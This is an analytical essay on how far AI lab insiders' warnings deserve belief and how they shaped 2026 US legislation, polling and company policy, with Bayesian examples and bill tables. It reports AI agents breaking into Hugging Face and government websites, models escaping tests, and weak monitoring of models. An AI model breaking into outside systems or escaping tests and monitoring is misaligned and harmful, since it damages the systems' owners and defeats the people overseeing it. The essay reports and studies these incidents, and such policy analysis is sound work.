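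His timeline runs until September 2027. According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. That fits his expectation that AI systems would soon act on their own for long periods. But his definition of AGI also requires them to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a cyberattack cannot show. Part of his evidence, the gold-medal score, was weaker than he told the senators.

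Jan Leike's claim that safety had lost out to products is harder to assess. The best support for it is the executives' answer to the two employees, which shows managers putting a release date ahead of a specific safety request. But that answer came two years after he resigned. California's complaint similarly alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development first, but it quotes current and former OpenAI employees, so it is partly insider testimony itself rather than an independent check. In OpenAI's favor, the company paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised. It has therefore put safety first at least once, although it took a public attack to make it do so.

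Statements by employees at OpenAI as well as Anthropic now support Jacob Coxon's description of his colleagues' fears. While he still worked at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote in a post, which thezvi reproduces, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Everyone who has expressed such fears by name works on safety or has a public record of concern, and nobody has polled the rest of the staff.

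### Why insiders deserve a hearing

The monitoring case shows the value of employees' inside access. In the spring of 2026, only someone inside OpenAI could have known that the company was testing its models with so little supervision. OpenAI told outsiders about it in August.

Some employees' willingness to give up money is another reason to take their accounts seriously. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his vested equity, and Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Others have spoken against their own interest without leaving. Evan Hubinger was describing the shortcomings of work he leads when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

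Similar complaints have come from other companies. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm filed for a former xAI engineer, alleges that an xAI executive, named as Mr. Ba, repeatedly rejected the engineer's insistence on safety mechanisms, while Musk expected proper testing. This is one side's pleading, but the engineer worked at a company with few ties to the people who complained about OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests, so the problem the two OpenAI employees described was not limited to OpenAI.

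### Who doubts them, and why

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Leike's resignation in May 2024 that such urgency revealed a distorted view of reality. He compared it to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners. People who work full-time on controlling superhuman AI may well underestimate how far away it is. But the comparison looks much weaker now, since two years later OpenAI's models were breaking into other companies' systems. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because an employee sees only one part of the company. The two who wrote to executives may not have known what other precautions OpenAI had considered.

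The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry about self-selection. In a 2024 essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, they argued that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. They thought the effect was stronger among safety researchers. The usual reply is that concern extends well beyond safety researchers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. But these respondents had also chosen to work on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the forecasters' was 0.38%, and months of discussion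 did little to close the gap. The forecasters have since proved too cautious about how fast AI would improve, which weakens their authority but doesn't prove the specialists right.

Employees who speak publicly are also self-selected. By either of two estimates, at least nine in ten staff at frontier developers did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". Jasmine Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed when she wrote made up 8% to 10% of staff, according to thezvi. Andrew Trask had earlier estimated 4%. Wang's guess implies a workforce of 14,000 to 17,000, while Trask took a figure of 26,000 from LinkedIn, so they mainly disagree about whom to count.

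Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, criticises the funding behind the warnings. She argues that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and careers where they do the most good, have built an industry around AI catastrophe with its own grants and jobs. The people giving these warnings do come from a small circle. Korbak and colleagues report that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had previously worked at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Coxon consulted Kokotajlo before he resigned. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has supported Redwood Research and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million.

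Some of that network openly encourages insiders to speak out. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Wiblin calls for more staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. An insider who does so can expect a welcome from campaigners and perhaps a job, as Kokotajlo's research group shows.

The strength of Weiss-Blatt's objection depends on what the insider claims. Shared funders and friends are far more likely to influence judgements and forecasts than facts, since they cannot change the wording of an exit agreement or the date on which a model reached the internet. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms before he had a career in advocacy, and the companies pay their researchers far more than nonprofits do, so his statements since then call for more caution than his refusal. Employees who stay also have a financial bias, because they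 hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that warnings of extinction and promises of abundance are part of the same hype, since both present the technology to the public as immensely powerful. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction so that regulation would protect them from open-source competitors. Both arguments fit chief executives better than employees who leave. They fit the observations least well, because a developer's failure to monitor its model gives customers no reason to buy it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's home state sued the company.

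### How far one resignation should move a reader

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a reader wonders whether a company skips safety tests it has promised to run. Before hearing from any insider, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4.

Then a safety researcher resigns, gives up valuable shares and says that the company skips tests. The reader asks how likely such a resignation would be in each case. If the charge is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that someone would resign like this within a year. If it is false, she puts the chance at 20%, because people can misunderstand what they see or bear grudges. The resignation is therefore three times as likely if the charge is true. Bayes' rule says to multiply the earlier odds by this ratio:

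1/4 × 60/20 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 43%. After one costly resignation, a reader should take the charge much more seriously but still think it slightly more likely to be false than true.

A resignation is stronger evidence when the researcher gives something up, because fewer people would make that sacrifice over a false charge. If the researcher had left for a better-paid job and lost nothing, the reader might put the chance of such a resignation at 40% even if the charge were false. The ratio would drop to 1.5 and the probability that the charge is true to 27%. An authentic-looking leaked test log that showed the gap would be far stronger evidence. If such a log is 100 times as likely to surface when the charge is true as when it is false, it alone would raise her estimate from 20% to 96%.

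The size of the company matters too. Suppose it were ten times as large, and each tenth of the staff had the same chance as before of producing a resignation. Somebody would then resign in 89% of years without a real problem and in nearly all years with one. A reader who learned only that at least one person had resigned should raise her estimate of the probability of a real problem from 20% to only 22%. This illustrates the self-selection objection that someone in a large enough workforce will almost always be alarmed.

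Now suppose that 13 employees sign a letter making the same charge. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so assume each signature is only twice as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. If all 13 had investigated separately, the combined ratio would be two multiplied by itself 13 times, or 8,192, and the reader could be nearly certain. But if they all heard about the skipped tests from one colleague and trusted him, they would have signed whether or not he was right, so their signatures add no evidence beyond his account.

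| Where the 13 signatories got their information | Combined ratio | Probability that the charge is true |
|---|---|---|
| One shared source | 2 | 33% |
| Three separate sources | 8 | 67% |
| Thirteen separate sources | 8,192 | 99.95% |

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter came from OpenAI, so they had heard many of the same discussions and were not fully independent sources. This matters less than it would for a letter based on what the signatories had heard, because theirs rests mostly on contracts and law.

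The same signatures can be nearly independent evidence for one claim but heavily dependent evidence for another. Hubinger and Balesni can each report first-hand that they fear AI could kill everyone. But because they and many of their colleagues think alike, their signatures together carry the weight of a few witnesses at most on whether it will.

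## What the accounts changed in politics and in the companies

Jacob Coxon's posts of September 2026 gave outsiders less to check than many earlier accounts, yet they drew a broader political reaction than any of them. Influence and accuracy therefore need separate evidence. Keck and Sikkink's stages offer a way to measure influence: an issue reaches the agenda, and then governments or companies change their stated positions, procedures, policies and finally behaviour.

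September 2026 is the best test of how far insiders can move an issue through those stages, but it is difficult to interpret because the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and heavy lobbying by the companies all happened within a few months.

### What was under way before Coxon resigned

The federal government had started to act on frontier AI three months earlier. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Amodei responded by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. On 25 June the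 House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the government's AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The July incidents sped up work on AI bills in Congress. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment the same day OpenAI made its admission. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the safety part of their June draft, that day too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing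 with Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks".

*The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back*, a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the Kill Switch Act as a response to hacks by rogue models (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The briefing is dated 8 September, and Coxon did not post until that evening, so his resignation cannot have influenced the description. But the incidents don't explain everything, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

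### From the resignation to the elections

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigned from Anthropic in posts on X. | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins in July. |
| 8 or 9 September | Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on independent auditors of AI. | The legislature had passed the bill. |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger backed Coxon, members of Congress called for new rules, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national ones. | Several federal bills dated from July. |
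| 12 September | Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman soon agreed. | Amodei had proposed mandatory testing in June and signed the staff letter in July. |
| 13–14 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules, and Trump called the danger a hoax. | Trump had repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. |
| 15 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. | They had introduced it a year earlier. |
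| 16 September | 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. | The FRONTIER Act was waiting in committee. |
| 29 September | AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. | Talks on voluntary standards were already advanced on 1 July. |
| October | Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. | The FTC had already opened its investigation. |
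| 3 November | Democrats won both chambers of Congress. | Opinion had been turning against data centres since February. |

Coxon did not set off the whole sequence, though anyone who read only the middle column could conclude otherwise. California's law is the clearest counterexample. The state's legislature ends its session in August in election years, so the decisive votes came before the post. Sources disagree on the signing date, but this hardly affects the point. The Straits Times gives 9 September, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, gives Tuesday, 8 September.

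OpenAI published its request to Congress within a day of Coxon's thread. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned models and mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment. He also endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had probably prepared the request earlier, since a company seldom settles so many positions overnight, but the uproar may have affected when it published.

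Coxon's influence is most plausible in Amodei's case. Calling for the industry to slow down went further than Amodei's earlier support for mandatory testing and for developing tools to pace AI, and he said publicly that he mostly agreed with Coxon. However, Carson (2026) notes in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that Amodei also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, combined the insiders' warnings with the incidents in his own appeal to Congress.

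### Attention and opinion

The case that insiders have influence is strongest when it comes to getting an issue onto the political agenda. Coxon's thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, and the singer Sheryl Crow shared the warning with her followers. The Wall Street Journal's profile, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, describes him as drawing the world's attention to worrying developments that had not attracted it on their own.

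Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. Some of them worked at nonprofits whose funders have ties to effective altruism. Supporters of faster AI development suspect a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the largest companies. The amplification is no sign of a plot, because campaign networks ordinarily amplify useful testimony, as Amnesty International did for Argentine exiles. But organised campaigners did bring the thread part of its audience, and an equally worried researcher without such friends might have reached far fewer people.

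It is unclear whether Coxon changed anyone's opinion, because public concern was high long before he resigned. In a Yahoo News survey of October 2025, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of respondents thought AI would probably become too advanced for people to control. In May 2026, voters preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In June, Verasight (2026) found that 89% of respondents would make companies publish the results of all their internal safety tests. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that majorities of both parties favoured a federal AI agency in every competitive state and district it surveyed.

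The survey behind Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* was almost certainly not a response to Coxon, although Data for Progress released it the day after he resigned. The pollsters had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before. They could hardly have interviewed that many people and processed the answers between his evening post and the release.

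A three-state survey by the same firm, reported in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, did come after the resignation. An NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also came after it.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
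| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely, 37% very urgent |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Whether the federal government should be able to block the release of AI it considers risky | 81% in favour |
| Program for Public Consultation | Published 20 July 2026 | National survey, alongside 11 states and 28 districts | Whether to create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 80% in favour nationally |
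| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence for good | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, in Common Dreams | Published October 2026 | More than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | Whether AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival | 65%, 61% and 60% agree |
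| NBC exit poll, in Lau and colleagues | 3 November 2026 | Voters in the midterm elections | Whether AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice | More than half |

The table summarizes some questions rather than giving their full wording. The difference between the 53% of October 2025 and the 60% to 65% a year later can't be used to measure Coxon's effect, because the polls differed in both wording and sample. More people will agree that AI "could eventually pose a risk" than that it is likely to destroy humanity, and likely voters in three Midwestern states don't represent all American adults. Guardrails Action also campaigns for strong regulation. To measure a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample.

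The exit poll suggests that AI mattered to voters, but its question combined AI with data centres, so people angry about electricity bills and people afraid of extinction would both have answered yes.

None of the reported results concerns whistleblower protection. Verasight's question about publishing safety tests is the closest, because employees would have less to reveal if companies had to publish all their safety test results. But legislators can't infer from support for disclosure whether voters would let an engineer break a confidentiality agreement.

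### What politicians and companies said

Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, found that Coxon drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier warnings by AI staff had, including from some who rarely take a forceful part in such debates. Democrats led the response, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Fewer Republicans joined in, but Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked Johnson to call a special session on AI.

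Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He said it reminded him of a 2025 conversation in which Elon Musk put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. Musk is much more powerful than Coxon, but Coxon's post gave Cruz a reason to discuss the estimate on a popular programme, along with legislation on catastrophic risks.

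Other lawmakers used the post to promote bills they had already written. Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for passing the Kill Switch Act. Trahan mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence. The quoted passages of Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to congressional leaders cite only the incidents. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their view that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer infrastructure. Solender also credits the insiders' warnings with reviving existing bipartisan proposals, which fits Lieu's and Trahan's remarks better than the senators' letter.

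OpenAI changed its position more than most politicians did. Two years after opposing SB 1047, it asked for national rules and backed California's rules as a model for them. This partly answers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo's charge that it wanted regulation only in the abstract. Reuters traced the change to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development, after some of OpenAI's agents went rogue. Stanciuc is more suspicious and remarks that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. None of the OpenAI requests listed in her article concerns protecting whistleblowers.

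The administration rejected the warnings. On 14 September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Serious critics make a similar argument, that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. That argument applies better to Amodei and Altman than to Coxon, who left the industry. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

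### New procedures, mostly voluntary

The White House answered the pressure with the accord of 29 September. Its signatories promised four layers of control, which Baker Botts sets out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

1. Companies monitor their models' alignment during training and deployment, including whether models break into outside systems.
2. Internal teams check that this monitoring works and fix what they find.
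3. Outside auditors assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The first two would have addressed the complaint of the two OpenAI employees who warned about thin monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. But the agreement is only 308 words long and nobody can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that it was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). The AP judged the country further from governing AI than it was a few years earlier, partly because the Trump administration had cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government.

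The government's reviews of new models are just as hard to assess. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when Coxon resigned, and neither they nor the companies have to release any results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check his account without an insider's help.

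Regulators who already had legal powers did more. In October the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Baker Botts links the tougher enforcement to the breaches, especially the Hugging Face breach. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, so Coxon is unlikely to have persuaded him to act. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, whose head, Jay Clayton, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

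In November a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes when an AI system malfunctions and report its findings to Congress. Moran, one of its three chairs, had introduced the Kill Switch Act before Coxon's post and had called for action after it, so both the incidents and the insiders may have influenced him.

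### The count of laws and bills

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main frontier safety or whistleblower bills that politicians promoted after Coxon's resignation.

| Measure | Evidence that insiders shaped it | Other causes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Moderate. AI staff campaigned for its predecessor, SB 1047. | The governor's expert report and Anthropic's support | In force |
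| SB 813, California | Weak. The votes came before Coxon's post. | A long dispute in Sacramento over who may verify AI systems | Signed |
| EU protection for reports under the AI Act | Weak. Negotiators agreed the act in December 2023. | The EU's 2019 whistleblower law | In force |
| AIWPA, the federal whistleblower bill | Strong. Its author says that AI whistleblowers approached him. | Support from whistleblower groups | Pending |
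| FRONTIER Act | Possible, for proposed terms on self-improving AI | The June draft, the July incidents and company support for audits | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Weak. Coxon gave its sponsors a new argument for it. | The July incidents | Pending |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Possible. Both senators questioned Saunders and Helen Toner in 2024. | The incidents, which revived the push for a vote | Pending |

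The evidence that insiders influenced politics is strongest for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA). In a June 2025 interview, Senator Charles Grassley described having AI whistleblowers "come to me and say that things aren't right" (quoted in *AI Whistleblower Bill “Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector”*, Whistleblower Network News). His office gave as a specific reason for the bill that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged staff from talking to the government (*Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025). Anonymous whistleblowers had already made that complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements to the SEC and shared it with his office. The co-sponsors listed by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) include Brian Schatz, who had questioned Altman about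 employee agreements in 2024.

The influence of the insiders' documents can be traced to the text of a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), but the bill has not passed. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's attempt to pass the AIWPA failed late that month and may have been one of these.

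The House also moved slowly. Obernolte and Trahan had split their June draft into 11 bills to suit the committees involved, and those that went to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package.

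Of the laws in force, SB 53 is the one insiders are most likely to have influenced, but the evidence is indirect. Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, before AI employees released their first public letters, so they did not start the effort. They lobbied for SB 1047, which failed, but some of its protections returned in SB 53 a year later. SB 53 names no insider, and the influence of victims is more visible, since California's 2026 law on chatbots and children, SB 1119, is known as "Adam's Law" (Blank Rome, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, 2026), apparently after Adam Raine.

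### What the companies did

Corporate promises are easier to count than to credit to anyone. The main ones that insiders had demanded or defended stood as follows:

- OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and nobody has shown that it has gone back on this. Here the insiders' part is beyond serious doubt.
- OpenAI and Anthropic published whistleblowing policies after outside campaigns, although new legal duties also pushed them.
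- OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.
- Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause in February 2026, seven months before Coxon resigned.
- Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, with restrictions.
- OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September.

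The pause is the largest change in behaviour and the closest to what Coxon wanted. It came within weeks of his posts, but also after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. He had asked for the whole industry to slow down, and a pause by one company under such pressure falls short of that. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised internally. Most of the public doesn't know their names, but they may have changed a release more directly than anyone who posted on X. Counting only public accounts therefore understates what insiders achieve.

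It also leaves out that employees may now find it harder to consult outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the time the White House accord was signed, and the three say their former colleagues are now afraid to seek outside advice. If they are right, OpenAI has lost some of the candour its new safety procedures need.

### The incoming majorities

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that they would need "to plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. Their most developed proposal is a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan may advance without Obernolte. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place. According to Politico, it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human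 involvement.

Other plans are less settled. In October one House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders opposed one because it would take over part of their work.

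The Democratic majorities can call witnesses and demand records without Republican help. Passing legislation is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Trump could then veto the bill, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override him. Investigations of OpenAI's dismissals or its unheeded warnings are therefore more likely in 2027 than a strict federal law. Even so, they will compete for attention with the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China, which dominated technology politics in November.

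### Insiders, incidents and lobbying

People who think insiders drive policy can point to the AIWPA, OpenAI's exit terms and Amodei's call to slow down. Another explanation is that incidents and company lobbying drive policy, and insiders supply quotations for it. The bills introduced within days of OpenAI's July disclosure support this explanation. So does the fact that Congress has adopted neither the slowdown insiders demanded nor the temporary ban Coxon suggested. The ideas that advanced furthest were disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, noted that both large developers and safety advocates support them.

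Super PACs tied to OpenAI and Anthropic had also spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races by October. These groups can raise unlimited sums for elections. Anthropic had been promoting its policy proposals to lawmakers since June. Its draft would let the government halt a model only over an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Truthout reports in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. If Congress adopts that threshold, the law will be much closer to the company's position than to its former employee's.

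The order of events gives each account some support. Legislators introduced bills after the July incidents without much public outcry, and the many calls for a vote came only after Coxon's post. This suggests that the incidents prompted the bills and Coxon's post drew attention to them. But this is only one sequence of events, and public anger about data centres was growing over the same period.

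The two accounts also overlap, because companies listen to staff they cannot easily replace. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a letter about pacing AI, so the company's later lobbying may reflect their views as well as its commercial interests.

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence for separating the causes. If OpenAI's request to Congress and Amodei's essay were nearly finished before the evening of 8 September, Coxon affected their timing at most. Correspondence in Trahan's office could show whether the new terms on self-improving AI came from employees, companies or her own staff. Pollsters could also randomly assign people to read about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's warning, both or neither. If the warning raised support for mandatory testing only among people who also read about the attack, insiders would need incidents to persuade people.

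The next Congress will further test how much influence the accounts have had. Companies have publicly asked for audits and incident reports, but protection for employees who report dangers that break no law mainly benefits insiders and the officials they would inform. If legislators require audits and incident reports but leave out that protection, lobbying will seem to have had more influence than the accounts. If they pass the AIWPA with that protection intact, the people who visited Grassley will have a good claim to have changed the law.
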